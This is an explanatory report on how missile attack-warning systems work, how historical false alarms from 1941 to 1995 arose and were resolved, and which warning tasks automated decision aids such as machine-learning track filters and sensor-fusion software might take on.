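# How automated decision aids should handle ambiguous attack warnings under time pressure

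## What attack-warning systems do and how much time they allow

An attack-warning system is a network of sensors, computers and command posts that a government uses to try to learn, within minutes, whether someone has fired missiles at it. It is part of the larger system for commanding nuclear forces. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, describe the American and Russian command systems as vast Cold War structures, each serving a single decision-maker, and China's as much simpler. Most of what outsiders know about attack warning comes from the American system, which has the fullest public record.

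Strategic warning is warning of missile attack on a homeland. Theater warning covers shorter-range attack on forces or allies in a region. Some military documents, however, reserve "strategic warning" for intelligence that an enemy is preparing to strike, and call the detection of missiles in flight "tactical warning". That is why the main American system for detecting an attack on the homeland is called Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment.

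### From the satellite to the president

If Russia launched an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a satellite in the US Space-Based Infrared System would detect the heat of the missile's engines within about a minute. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), the US military began deploying this system in 2011 to replace satellites from the 1970s, and now plans to replace it as well.

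In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by two US senators, Hart and Goldwater (1980) explained that the system compares each infrared signature with those of earlier Soviet launches, and that other events in the atmosphere and on the ground can give similar readings. A heat signature alone therefore does not prove that a missile has been launched. Ground stations process the satellite data and send the result simultaneously to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US-Canadian command in Colorado; US Strategic Command in Omaha, which runs the nuclear forces; and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon.

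The next step is correlation, which means checking whether reports from different sensors describe the same event. Under Strategic Command's 2011 procedures, a unit called the Missile and Space Domain does this and makes a recommendation to NORAD's commander, who assesses whether North America is under attack.

Radars at five sites, in Greenland, Britain, Alaska, California and Massachusetts, provide a second check on satellite warnings. According to Knight-Boyle (2025) in *All the King's Weapons*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists, they have a range of 3,000 miles and detect a missile roughly ten minutes after launch, depending on where it was launched. The military calls this double check dual phenomenology, meaning confirmation from two kinds of sensor that rely on different physics. The satellite detects a burning engine and the radar detects a solid object, so whatever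 causes a false reading in one should not, in principle, affect the other.

The warning then moves up the chain of command in stages. Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that advisers first try to confirm the event against whatever intelligence they have. More senior people then join the call, and the president joins if the matter is serious enough. In a massive surprise attack, duty officers would probably skip most of those steps and bring in the president immediately.

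### Detection, discrimination and notification

The most detailed public account of how the military divides this work is Strategic Command's instruction SI 534-16, dated September 2011. The command released a redacted copy in November 2018 after a freedom-of-information request from the Nautilus Institute, a security research group. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”* (Hayes, 2026) reproduces long passages from it. Hayes, the institute's director, thinks the main design still holds, but he cautions that later orders may have superseded the instruction and that newer equipment may have replaced much of what it describes.

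The instruction gives warning three roles. Detection means picking out an event, such as a missile launch or a nuclear explosion, from known satellites and from background noise such as the aurora, solar glare and radio interference. Discrimination means using the event's direction, location and other features to work out whether it threatens US interests. Notification means sending the results to command centers, by computer link or by voice, with the who, what, when and where that a commander needs.

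An error can occur at any of the three. If a crew mistakes solar glare for a rocket plume, detection has failed, but if it mistakes a real Russian test launch for an attack, the failure is one of discrimination, because the sensor correctly detected a launch. Real launches are common. Hayes cites a figure of six to 20 missiles in an uneventful shift at Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado, where crews run the infrared satellites, and notes that combatants in a regional war may fire hundreds in a day. Much of the crews' daily work therefore involves real missiles headed elsewhere.

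For each role, the instruction links the system's performance to how often it produces an anomalous report. Operators can adjust that relationship, but "the anomalous report potential can never be eliminated". A detector that responds to fainter plumes will also respond to more glare. Hart and Goldwater had described the same tradeoff three decades earlier, calling it "a continuing problem" to make the sensors sensitive enough to detect every launch without overwhelming the crews with irrelevant detections.

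The instruction also repeatedly requires that warning information be "unambiguous". Hayes finds this hard to reconcile with the admission about anomalous reports, and he has a point. Real sensor data arrive degraded, and a procedure or software that assumes clean data will perform worst when its users most need help.

### Three levels of conference

When data looked threatening or ambiguous, the command posts of 1980 opened a formal telephone conference. Hart and Goldwater describe three levels.

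A missile display conference brought together the duty officers at the command posts to evaluate sensor data. It ended when NORAD's commander judged whether North America faced a threat. If he saw a possible threat, a threat assessment conference followed, with more senior people such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Its members could direct first steps to help forces survive, such as preparing an airborne command post for takeoff. The last level, the missile attack conference, brought in all senior personnel, including the president.

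| Conference | 1979 | January–June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, to evaluate a possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

The routine conferences dealt with harmless detections and changes to the position or set-up of sensors. A decaying rocket body, simulated data that had entered a live computer, a Soviet training launch and a faulty chip prompted the four threat assessments. Officers had never convened a missile attack conference by the time the senators reported in October 1980. According to Hayes, no comparable count for recent years is public.

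Procedures have since changed. Knight-Boyle distinguishes between an emergency conference, where officials discuss the threat and how to respond, and a nuclear decision conference, which the Pentagon command center opens once the president wants to discuss strike options.

### The time budget

A missile from Russian territory would take about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine close to the American coast might take half that, according to the Congressional Research Service. The whole process from warning to response must fit within that time if the president is to have the option of responding before the warheads land. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) gives a minute-by-minute schedule for an attack by Russian ICBMs. Bruce Blair had served as a launch officer for Minuteman, the American silo-based ICBM, and spent decades studying nuclear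 command.

| Minutes after launch | Step in Blair's schedule |
|---|---|
| 1 | Infrared satellite detects the missile's plume |
| 4 | Warning teams must report their confidence in a threat: none, medium or high |
| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president and call in advisers |
| 9–10 | Head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat and the options |
| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles; teams confirm the attack and update likely targets |
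| 10–17 | President deliberates |
| 17–20 | President gives an order and proves their identity; the Pentagon transmits it |
| 20–22 | Launch crews authenticate the order and prepare their missiles |
| 22–27 | American ICBMs leave their silos |
| 27–30 | First Russian warheads explode |

The warning teams have about three minutes between the satellite's detection and their first report. Faster software could shorten that interval or let the teams do more within it. But it couldn't bring the missile into radar range sooner, so data from radar, the second kind of sensor, arrives only while the president is already deliberating. Knight-Boyle points out that a president who feels rushed may decide before the radars have provided any data.

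Estimates of the president's share of this time vary, but analysts agree that it is a matter of minutes. Blair's schedule leaves about seven minutes. The Congressional Research Service reports that some analysts expect less than ten, while Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, estimates two or three at best. These are outsiders' reconstructions, and they depend on assumptions about how long confirmation takes and how late the silo missiles can safely launch.

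Missiles launched from submarines arrive too soon for this schedule. Blair allows ten minutes from the president's decision to the end of the ICBM salvo. If the incoming missiles take fifteen minutes to arrive, that leaves five for detection, assessment, notification and the decision, and the first report alone takes four. Hart and Goldwater noted that submarine missiles could also destroy many of the ground sensors and command posts, so the full warning system might work only briefly.

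At four in the morning on October 3, 1979, the Pentagon telephoned Colonel William Odom, a White House military assistant, to report a submarine-launched missile off the coast of Oregon. The report was false, but Odom wrote afterwards in a memorandum that it had made him wonder how to use "the remaining four or five minutes". The National Security Archive, a nongovernmental institute that publishes declassified records, included the memorandum in *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

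### Why the minutes matter: launch on warning

Launch on warning means firing nuclear weapons in response to warning of an attack, before the attack lands. "Launch under attack" often means the same thing, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff defined the two identically during the Cold War. But Strategic Air Command, which then ran the bombers and ICBMs, used "launch under attack" for a slightly later response that waited for confirmation (National Security Archive, 2019).

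The option to launch on warning rests on the concern that an enemy could destroy ICBMs in their silos, which are fixed targets. A president who waits for proof of an attack may lose part of the force, but missiles fired early cannot be called back. The cut-off at about minute 17 exists because of these silo missiles. Submarines and bombers impose no such deadline. In Blair's schedule, American submarines start firing 35 to 40 minutes after the Russian launch, when warheads have already landed, and bombers strike hours later.

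According to the National Security Archive, the first early-warning radars, in the early 1960s, gave about 15 minutes' notice of an ICBM attack, and the infrared satellites of the 1970s extended this to 25 to 30 minutes. Planners could use the extra time to check a warning, but it also made it practical to fire before the incoming missiles landed.

The president remains free to wait. A Reagan-era directive said that the United States should not rely on launch on warning in an "irrevocable manner", but should leave Soviet planners unsure what it would do. Russia seems to have a similar option, and the National Security Archive considers remarks Vladimir Putin made in 2018 strong evidence of it. Officials have disagreed since the 1960s about whether any country should keep the option. As long as it exists, a two-minute delay in receiving a warning or sorting it out uses up a large part of the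 time for deciding.

### Theater missile defense

Warning of shorter-range attacks uses much of the same equipment. A U.S. Space Force mission document assigns both strategic and theater warning to one unit, Delta 4. Theater warning reports travel through a separate network, the Theater Event System. Under the 2011 instruction, a central site in Colorado processed satellite data for this network. Crews at mobile-force ground stations in Germany, Qatar, South Korea and Japan could also receive data directly from the satellites and send warnings over nearby forces' tactical networks.

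Theater missiles have short flights, and the people under them mostly need to take cover or prepare interceptors. Commanders therefore adopted what the instruction calls "assured" warning, which prioritizes speed over certainty and accepts more false reports. The crew that first detects a launch opens a conference call and immediately reports it to both the forces in danger and the center responsible for verifying the event, so verification comes after the warning. In peacetime an operator must take two separate actions to release a report, but in a crisis the site commander may reduce this to one.

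### Decision aids and the ways they can be wrong

A decision aid is software that turns sensor and intelligence data into an assessment, alert or recommendation for a human decision-maker. The idea predates modern AI. In a 1980 memorandum published by the National Security Archive, Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that short flight times required a "semi-automated" warning system to combine the output of many sensors and present it quickly. Saltini and colleagues similarly describe decision-support systems as tools that combine sensor readings, intelligence reports and live communications into one picture and help commanders compare courses of action.

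An attack is either under way or it is not, and the aid either raises an alarm or stays quiet. That makes four possible outcomes:

- **Hit:** an alarm during a real attack.
- **Miss:** no alarm during a real attack.
- **False alarm:** an alarm when there is no attack.
- **Correct dismissal:** no alarm when there is no attack.

The 2011 instruction has close equivalents of both errors for a single missile launch. A theater crew makes a "false report" when it reports an event that never happened, and commits a "mission failure" when it fails to release a valid event.

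The president must also choose whether to launch or hold back. *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues, 2023) considers both options for real and false warnings, and identifies two outcomes to avoid, failing to respond to a real attack and responding to a false warning with a strike that cannot be recalled. A false alarm from software can lead to a mistaken strike only after several human decisions, and how much protection those decisions give depends on the people making them and the time they have.

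How much an alarm is worth also depends on the base rate, which is the share of all events a system examines that are real attacks. From January 1979 through June 1980, American officers held 147 missile display conferences on possible threats to North America, and none concerned an actual attack. This record is not enough to determine the true rate, which may also rise sharply in a crisis, but it does show that an event on an ordinary day is very unlikely to be an attack before anyone considers the sensor reading.

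## How past attack warnings have failed

Governments have released detailed records of only a few false attack warnings, most of them American. The two alarms of June 1980 have the fullest record because the Pentagon, two senators and congressional auditors all investigated them. Their accounts give the same cause but differ on some of the timing.

### The faulty chip, May and June 1980

In 1980 NORAD's computers sent a continuous test message to Strategic Air Command in Nebraska, the Pentagon command center and the Pentagon's backup center in Maryland, so that each could see that its line was working. As Hart and Goldwater explain, the message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. Then a chip in the small computer that assembled these messages began to fail, replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random, in different parts of the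 message and for different recipients.

The satellites, the radars and NORAD's main computer were working correctly. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route, so the false numbers never appeared there, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter. NORAD's officers therefore had to tell colleagues whose screens showed an attack that there was none.

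The first sign came on May 28, when Strategic Air Command's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds. At nearly the same moment, the backup center's display showed 9,000. The readings vanished so quickly that nobody alerted any forces. NORAD began a technical investigation.

On June 3, the false readings came and went for about half an hour. The timeline below combines Brown's memorandum, the senators' report and the National Security Archive's *3/6 June False Indications*, a talking paper NORAD staff wrote that July. Its times are measured from the first false threat on Strategic Air Command's display, at about 2:25 a.m. in Washington.

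| Minute | Event on June 3, 1980 |
|---|---|
| −4 | The Pentagon's display shows missiles on non-threatening paths for a few seconds |
| 0 | Strategic Air Command's display shows two submarine-launched missiles, then 200 |
| 2 | Its duty controller sends bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start engines |
| 3 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected a launch |
| About 4 | The display has cleared; crews shut down their engines but stay aboard |
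| 6 | The same display shows 2,020 ICBMs |
| 12 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 submarine-launched missiles |
| 14 | The Pentagon's duty officer opens a missile display conference |
| 15 | NORAD assesses the data as false |
| 24 | The duty officer raises the call to a threat assessment conference |
| 26 | Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 29 | NORAD formally reports that there is no attack |
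| 32 | The conference ends |
| 33 | Strategic Air Command ends its alert |

Air Force personnel told the senators' investigators that every command post had rejected the data within minutes because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and the command posts were seeing different things. At one point the Pentagon's screen showed 220 ICBMs as having already landed. In *False Missile Alerts*, Brown (1980) told Carter that the right people had recognized the error within two to three minutes.

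Yet the alert lasted 33 minutes, slightly longer than an ICBM takes to arrive from Russia. The oddest step came at minute 24, when the duty officer convened a threat assessment conference, calling in more senior people about data that he and his colleagues already disbelieved. Hart and Goldwater say he did it to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But convening the conference triggered protective steps, and Pacific Command's aircraft took off. It stayed up for several hours, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). The aircraft reserved for the president near Washington had already taxied into position for takeoff, but a Pentagon watch officer held it there.

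The accounts conflict on when NORAD gave its assessment. In Brown's memorandum, NORAD gives it only after the threat assessment conference has begun, but the talking paper puts a finding of "false" nine minutes before that conference. Hart and Goldwater also describe a telephone call, absent from the other two accounts, in which NORAD denied any launches. They place this call before the bomber crews received their orders. If NORAD did deny the attack that early, procedure caused the delay, since the command posts already had the information they needed.

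The fault returned on the afternoon of June 6. Hart and Goldwater write that NORAD had set up its computers as they were on June 3 to reproduce the error and find its source. This time Strategic Air Command's display showed 2,000 ICBMs, the Pentagon's showed six missiles and the backup center's showed 2,020. NORAD had installed software to catch a repeat of the error, but it didn't stop the false messages. Bomber crews started their engines again. NORAD reported that it had no confidence in the data, and the display conference ended four minutes after the first reading. Strategic Air Command kept its alert going for another 13 minutes.

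GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's audit office, lists a threat assessment conference on June 6, 1980, probably by mistake. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written that same day, puts the alarm below that level, as does Brown's memorandum.

Investigators blamed a 46-cent chip. They were probably right, but stray 2s from the chip do not explain readings of six or 9,000 missiles. In July, Brown also told Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the suspect chip fail again in tests.

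### Repairs, and how much the human safeguards were worth

NORAD changed the test message so that it no longer resembled an attack warning. Engineers added software that compared each outgoing message with the data behind it, and error-detecting codes that reveal when a message has changed in transit. NORAD's command post also got its first display of what it was sending to everyone else. A permanent voice line connected the command posts, so an officer could immediately tell the others when a display was false.

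Strategic Air Command also changed its rule for alerting bombers. Starting engines is a reversible measure, meaning crews can undo it, and Brown had defended doing it on any warning. The bombers no longer flew on constant airborne alert as they had in the 1950s and 1960s, so they needed every available minute to escape. After June, under most conditions, the duty officer had to compare NORAD's message with data coming directly from the sensors. NORAD's talking paper appears to set the new standard at medium or high confidence from NORAD, or a direct report from satellites or coastal radar. This check made the response slightly slower but would have prevented both June alerts.

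Judgments of the danger varied. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States had in no way come close to nuclear war, because people had correctly recognized the machines' errors. GAO's auditors thought the false messages had "nearly caused an international crisis", and GAO testified four years later that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studied the incidents, argued that the same errors might have had worse consequences during a political crisis or a simultaneous Soviet missile test.

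Pavel Podvig, an analyst of Russian nuclear forces, reconstructed the June alarms from declassified documents and concluded that having a human in the loop does not guarantee much. The duty officers had satellite and radar data showing no attack, but they still gave weight to a screen of changing numbers. Their checklists were written on the assumption that the Soviet Union might attack at any minute, and included no step that let an officer declare the display untrustworthy and stop. On June 6, Strategic Air Command sounded the alarm again even though everyone knew the system had recently produced false messages.

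Podvig asks readers to imagine that the screen had shown an AI-generated assessment that same night instead of a count. Calling NORAD might not have settled anything if nobody there knew how the software had reached its answer.

His argument about procedure is strong, but he may judge the officers too harshly. They limited the alert to reversible steps because they could check the sensors separately from NORAD's summary. A decision aid that merged every source into one assessment and hid the separate readings would remove the evidence they used. Experiments would have to establish how readily people challenge a machine's output, but in June 1980 even correct doubts took half an hour to have their full effect.

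### Radar echoes: the moon and a falling rocket

On October 5, 1960, the new early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, showed a mass of objects coming over the Arctic. According to *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015), the system indicated an attack with 99.9 percent certainty. The radar was receiving echoes from the rising moon.

A radar measures distance by timing its echoes. An echo from an object at the edge of Thule's range, about 2,500 nautical miles away, returned in about three hundredths of a second. An echo from the moon took more than two and a half seconds, and the radar sent many more pulses in that time. A computer that matched the late echo with a recent pulse would place the moon a few thousand miles away. This explanation is consistent with the fix Scripps News describes, in which engineers made the radar change frequency faster than a pulse could reach the moon and return,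 so that an old echo no longer matched a recent pulse.

The station was also incomplete. According to Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, an Air Force history of the radar network, Thule had begun initial operation only on October 1, with four large search radars. The original design included tracking radars, partly to reduce false alarms, but the Air Force had postponed them to save money. Builders finished the first one at Thule in July 1961.

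NORAD had good reasons to doubt the warning. Time magazine later recounted that the computers gave no launch point or predicted impact point for any of the objects. Commonplace Facts (2025), a popular history site and a weaker source, adds that intelligence credited the Soviet Union with only four working ICBMs, and that NORAD's intelligence chief pointed out that Nikita Khrushchev was in New York. Accounts differ on whether the screens showed about a hundred objects or a thousand, and on how far the alarm spread. Time's *Reaching for the Moon* describes bombers poised on runways, while the National Security Archive notes only that officials quickly understood the report to be false. The usual accounts do not say how long that took.

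The false report that woke Colonel Odom in October 1979 had a similar origin. A coastal radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, picked up a spent rocket body about to fall out of orbit, and the system calculated a launch point and an impact point. Those details make a track look like a missile, and their absence had been the clue that helped at Thule.

### Test data on live displays, 1979

On November 9, 1979, displays at NORAD, Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon showed a massive Soviet attack. NORAD had been running software that simulated one, and the simulated data had somehow reached the live warning system.

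*A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, from the Union of Concerned Scientists, repeats the popular account that a technician caused the NORAD false alarm by loading a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive calls this "wrong tape" story a distortion. In March 1980, after four months of investigation, NORAD's commander told the Air Force chief of staff that his staff could not reproduce the failure. He did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

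This alarm looked more credible than the one in June 1980. The simulated attack was designed to be realistic, and all the command posts received the same picture, so comparing screens could not expose it. Staff could tell it was false by checking the sensors, which had detected no launches. NORAD officers later told Senator Hart that they had seen "a very high probability" of a false warning almost from the start. According to press reports, the alarm lasted about six minutes. In that time, ten fighters took off, along with the president's airborne command post, which did not have the president aboard.

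Robert Gates, a former White House aide who later became defense secretary, wrote that Odom woke national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to report 2,200. A third call, reporting that other warning systems showed nothing, came a minute before Brzezinski meant to telephone Carter. The National Security Archive's 2012 account places these calls on November 9. But news reports put that day's alarm in the middle of the morning, and the hour of the calls and the rising missile count both resemble the alarm of June 3, 1980, so Gates may have misdated a real call.

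The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, read about the alarm in the American press and wrote to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". One danger was that Soviet warning officers might see American forces going on alert and raise an alarm of their own. When reporters later asked the Pentagon about this, an official said only that he hoped Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

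Before the incident, NORAD had requested a separate computer for testing but did not get one for lack of funds. Afterwards the Air Force spent $16 million on a test center outside the command post. Test data was treated as real twice more before the center opened. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980), a computer at a new radar site processed a simulated target as a real one on March 5, 1980, and the next day an Australian ground station sent out test data as real because a switch was in the wrong position. NORAD generals were monitoring both tests. Before the second, staff had briefed every user and turned on warning lights in the command post. Everyone recognized the errors immediately, and no forces reacted.

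### The Soviet satellite alarm and Stanislav Petrov, 1983

Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, computers at a Soviet warning center south of Moscow reported that a satellite had detected an ICBM launch from the United States. Four more reports followed, and the system rated them at its highest level of reliability. The cause was sunlight reflecting off high clouds at an angle that made it look like the heat of rocket engines.

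The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the alarm was false. In interviews after the Cold War, he explained that he did not believe the United States would start a nuclear war with five missiles, that he did not fully trust the new satellite system, and that the specialists watching its optical image had seen no rocket plume. Ground radars could not yet have detected missiles from America, which would still have been below their horizon. Petrov made his report within minutes, but he recalled waiting 23 minutes before he could be sure that nothing was coming.

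Much of this record depends on the recollections of Petrov and a former commander, General Yury Votintsev. Russia has published little documentation. Petrov's job was to assess the satellite data and report it to a higher command, which had other sources. He had no authority to launch anything, although the legend that grew around the case has him refusing to launch missiles or press a button. The Russian government has since maintained that its leaders would never have acted on one source alone.

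Petrov's judgment still mattered. Relations were very tense, three weeks after a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, and an endorsement from the warning center would have made the alarm more credible to the leadership. Nobody can know how they would have responded. Petrov later described his confidence as about fifty-fifty. His reasoning also assumed that a real attack would involve many missiles at once, but an enemy could have begun with a small salvo to destroy command posts.

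### Real launches taken for possible attacks

In some cases the sensors correctly detected a launch, but it was hard to tell what it meant. On March 14, 1980, a Soviet submarine crew on a training exercise fired four missiles from near the Kuril Islands, north of Japan. Odom (1980) told Brzezinski in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that launches from there were not unusual. But early tracking gives only a set of possible paths, and for one missile these included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Officers held a threat assessment conference until the danger had passed.

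On January 25, 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from Norway's northern coast to study the aurora. To a Russian radar crew, it looked like a missile fired by an American submarine. A single missile could have begun an attack by exploding at high altitude and blinding Russia's radars. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the notice never reached the crew.

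The warning went up to President Boris Yeltsin. Within minutes, continued tracking showed that the rocket was not heading for Russia, and it fell into the sea near Spitsbergen about 24 minutes after launch. Yeltsin announced the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Some analysts regard this as the closest call since the Cold War. Others think that the Russian system handled an unfamiliar rocket normally and that Yeltsin dramatized the episode for his domestic audience. Passing one message on to the radar crew would probably have prevented the alarm.

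### A real attack dismissed: Pearl Harbor, 1941

Everyone who doubted these false alarms was right, but at Pearl Harbor an officer doubted a warning of a real attack. At 7:02 a.m. on December 7, 1941, two US Army privates at a mobile radar on the north shore of Oahu, Joseph Lockard and George Elliott, saw the largest echo they had ever seen, more than 130 miles away. They telephoned the Army's information center, where the only officer present was Lieutenant Kermit Tyler, a fighter pilot on his second shift there.

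Tyler knew that a flight of American B-17 bombers was due from California on nearly the same bearing, so he decided that the radar had detected them and told the privates not to worry. The echo came from the first wave of Japanese aircraft, which began bombing the harbor at about 7:55. The privates' call reached Tyler between about 7:15 and 7:20, so acting on it would have given the defenders roughly 35 to 40 minutes of warning.

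The radar and its operators had worked properly. Tyler discounted their report because he had a harmless explanation that fitted what he knew. Much the same reasoning led NORAD in 1960 and Petrov in 1983 to the right conclusion. One difference is that Tyler didn't test his explanation. Lockard did not tell him how large the echo was, Tyler did not ask, and the center had no reliable way to tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones. In June 1980, by contrast, the officers could check their doubts against sensors that would have detected a real launch.

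### How often warnings arise

The famous cases are a tiny fraction of the events that warning crews examine. *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, lists how many conferences NORAD held each year from 1977 through 1983 to assess warnings. In 1980, NORAD held 3,815 routine display conferences and 149 conferences to evaluate possible threats to North America, both far more than in 1979. The number of threat evaluation conferences rose every year, from 43 in 1977 to 255 in 1983.

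Marsh attributes the increase to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and new criteria for convening a conference, so the growth does not mean the system was getting worse. Over the seven years, officers held 999 conferences on possible threats and six threat assessment conferences, and none of them involved an attack.

These totals understate the number of false messages created inside the computers, because the routine conferences did not cover them. NORAD officials told Hart and Goldwater that such messages might occur two or three times a year, but NORAD had kept no record of them before June 1980. Marsh, who used a strict definition, counted no false alarms from 1981 to early 1985, but Bruce Blair wrote in the 1990s that failures had continued without leading to alerts.

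No country has ever made a nuclear missile attack on the homeland of a nuclear-armed state, so the record of false alarms cannot show how often warning systems would miss a real attack, or how crews would perform if one arrived among false readings. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the command post crews, who spent half an hour sorting out bad data on June 3, could have recognized a real attack during that time.

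### Types of failure

Some incidents combined several types of failure. In June 1980 a hardware fault started the alarms and procedure prolonged them.

| Type | Cases | What went wrong | Evidence against the mistaken reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Thule, 1960; Mount Hebo, 1979; Soviet satellite, 1983 | A real signal from a harmless source looked like a missile | At Thule, no launch or impact points; in 1983, too few missiles and no visible plume |
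| Software or computer hardware | May and June 1980 | A chip changed the missile counts in outgoing messages | Sensors detected nothing; command posts saw different numbers |
| Test data | November 1979; March 1980 | Simulated attacks or targets entered the live system | Sensors detected nothing; in March, staff knew a test was under way |
| Context | Pearl Harbor, 1941; Kuril Islands, 1980; Norwegian rocket, 1995 | The sensor detected a real object and people misjudged, or could not yet tell, what it was | In 1980 and 1995, further tracking; in 1941, the size of the echo, which Tyler never learned |
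| Procedure | June 3 and 6, 1980 | Alerts continued after officers had rejected the data | NORAD's repeated denials |

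## Choosing which tasks to give the machine

The designer of a decision aid first has to choose which warning tasks to give to software. There are at least five: finding a signal in noisy data, combining sources into one picture, spotting faulty sensors, judging what the other side intends, and recommending an action. Developers have plenty of data for training software to find signals but almost none for training it to judge intent. An error also tends to do more harm the closer it comes to the final decision. These are both reasons to use machines for the early tasks and leave the last ones to people.

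### Finding a signal

A Space Force press release by Sodders (2023), *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development*, reports that the crews handle more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with some 1,200 false alarms for every real event. That works out to only five or six real events a month. Hayes's figure of six to 20 missiles in an uneventful shift works out to hundreds a month, so Sodders is probably counting something different. Either way, crews spend much of their time on objects that are not missiles.

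To reduce that load, the Space Force funded a machine-learning filter for false tracks. A track is a series of detections that a computer has attributed to one moving object. Northrop Grumman developed the filter, which compares features such as a track's speed and altitude with those of archived real and false tracks. Sodders reports that a trial on more than 100,000 tracks cut false ones by 80 percent without discarding a real event. Northrop Grumman's *Ground Systems* page gives the reduction as 70 percent.

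With 80 percent of false alarms removed, crews would still see about 240 for each real event. The filter lost no real events in the trial, but the press release does not give the number of real events tested. If the trial had the same 1,200-to-one ratio of false alarms to real events, it included about 80 real events. A filter that wrongly discarded one real missile in 50 would have roughly a one-in-five chance of losing none of them.

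The filter's safety also depends on how it handles tracks it doubts. Sodders writes that it will reduce the false events "presented to operators", which suggests that it will hide some tracks. But John Stengel, a Northrop director, told the defense technology publication C4ISRNET that the software would show a doubtful track to the operator, who would decide. Showing doubtful tracks saves less work but is safer. If the software hides a real missile, nobody later in the process can question the mistake, and the next chance to detect the missile comes when it reaches radar range. Losing one track among hundreds would matter little in a large attack, but in a small attack that track could be the only early warning.

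Finding signals is still the task with the best training data. Missiles fly somewhere in the world every day, and analysts can usually identify each one afterwards. But no archive contains a massed nuclear attack, and Stengel said developers must add new weapons to the training data as countries introduce them.

There seems to be no public confirmation that the filter ever entered service. Sodders expected the Space Force to accept it by early 2025, and Reim's *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* reported that operational use would start that year. In September 2025 Space Operations Command accepted new software for processing missile-warning data in Colorado, but its announcement does not mention the filter. As late as November 2026, Agahi's *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* described the filter only as something Northrop had been developing in 2024.

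### Fusing sources

Fusion means combining data from different sensors and reports into a single account of events. The case for automating it is that people with too much data ignore some of it. An official quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine, discussing the tracking of objects in orbit, warned that an overloaded analyst "picks their favorite rather than leveraging the suite".

In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the military, was seeking software that combines live video, satellite imagery, radar, other sensor feeds and classified intelligence reports into a continuously updated picture of space and missile threats. Its call for proposals, *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, requires new data to reach the user's display within five seconds, and preferably within two.

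The call also requires "transparent reasoning", a confidence score for each output, and data provenance, meaning a record of where each piece of information came from. Provenance may be the most valuable of these because it would let users separately check the sensors behind a merged assessment, as officers could in June 1980.

The requirements are much stricter about speed than about accuracy. The five-second limit is mandatory, but the call sets no maximum rate of false alarms or misses. It lists evidence of better accuracy than existing systems, and of testing against realistic cases, only as "differentiators" that would help a bid. The call does require vendors to give the government enough documentation to evaluate their models, and later stages of the contract may add firm standards.

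The alerts must also support an analyst who approves each step, a person who supervises and can intervene, or an automated workflow. These uses have different tolerances for error. An analyst who checks alerts can accept many false ones, while an automated system acts on whatever it receives. The same alert and confidence score should not serve both without separate testing for each.

There is less training data for fusion than for detection. Satellites and radars both observe many test launches and space launches, so developers can learn how the two kinds of data fit together. But they have no intelligence reports, satellite detections or radar tracks from an actual nuclear attack. The Defense Innovation Unit counts the ability to generate or use synthetic data as a plus, although synthetic attacks include only what their designers thought to put in them.

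The call covers space and missile threats in general and does not focus specifically on nuclear attack. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, say that AI for nuclear operations is "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon for now, behind planning, intelligence analysis and office work. AI may therefore reach nuclear warning mainly through systems the military buys for other purposes, such as theater warning, which uses much of the same equipment.

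### Spotting faulty sensors

Agahi suggests that AI could examine sensor readings for unusual patterns that indicate a malfunction. Equipment faults caused several of the best-known false alarms. Developers do not need many examples of failure for this task, because software can learn what a working sensor's output looks like from years of routine data and flag departures from it.

But a real attack would also look abnormal. Software trained on peacetime readings might mistake hundreds of simultaneous launches for a broken sensor and advise the crew to distrust the sensor during an attack. To avoid this, the designer can have the software check the equipment in ways that should not depend on the number of missiles, such as whether a sensor's internal temperature is normal, whether a signal arrived with the right timing, or whether an outgoing message matches the data behind it.

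Simple rules can catch some faults without AI. The message checks that NORAD added after June 1980 would have exposed the faulty chip immediately, and engineers can work out in advance how such rules will behave. Machine learning is more useful for gradual or unfamiliar faults that nobody has written a rule for.

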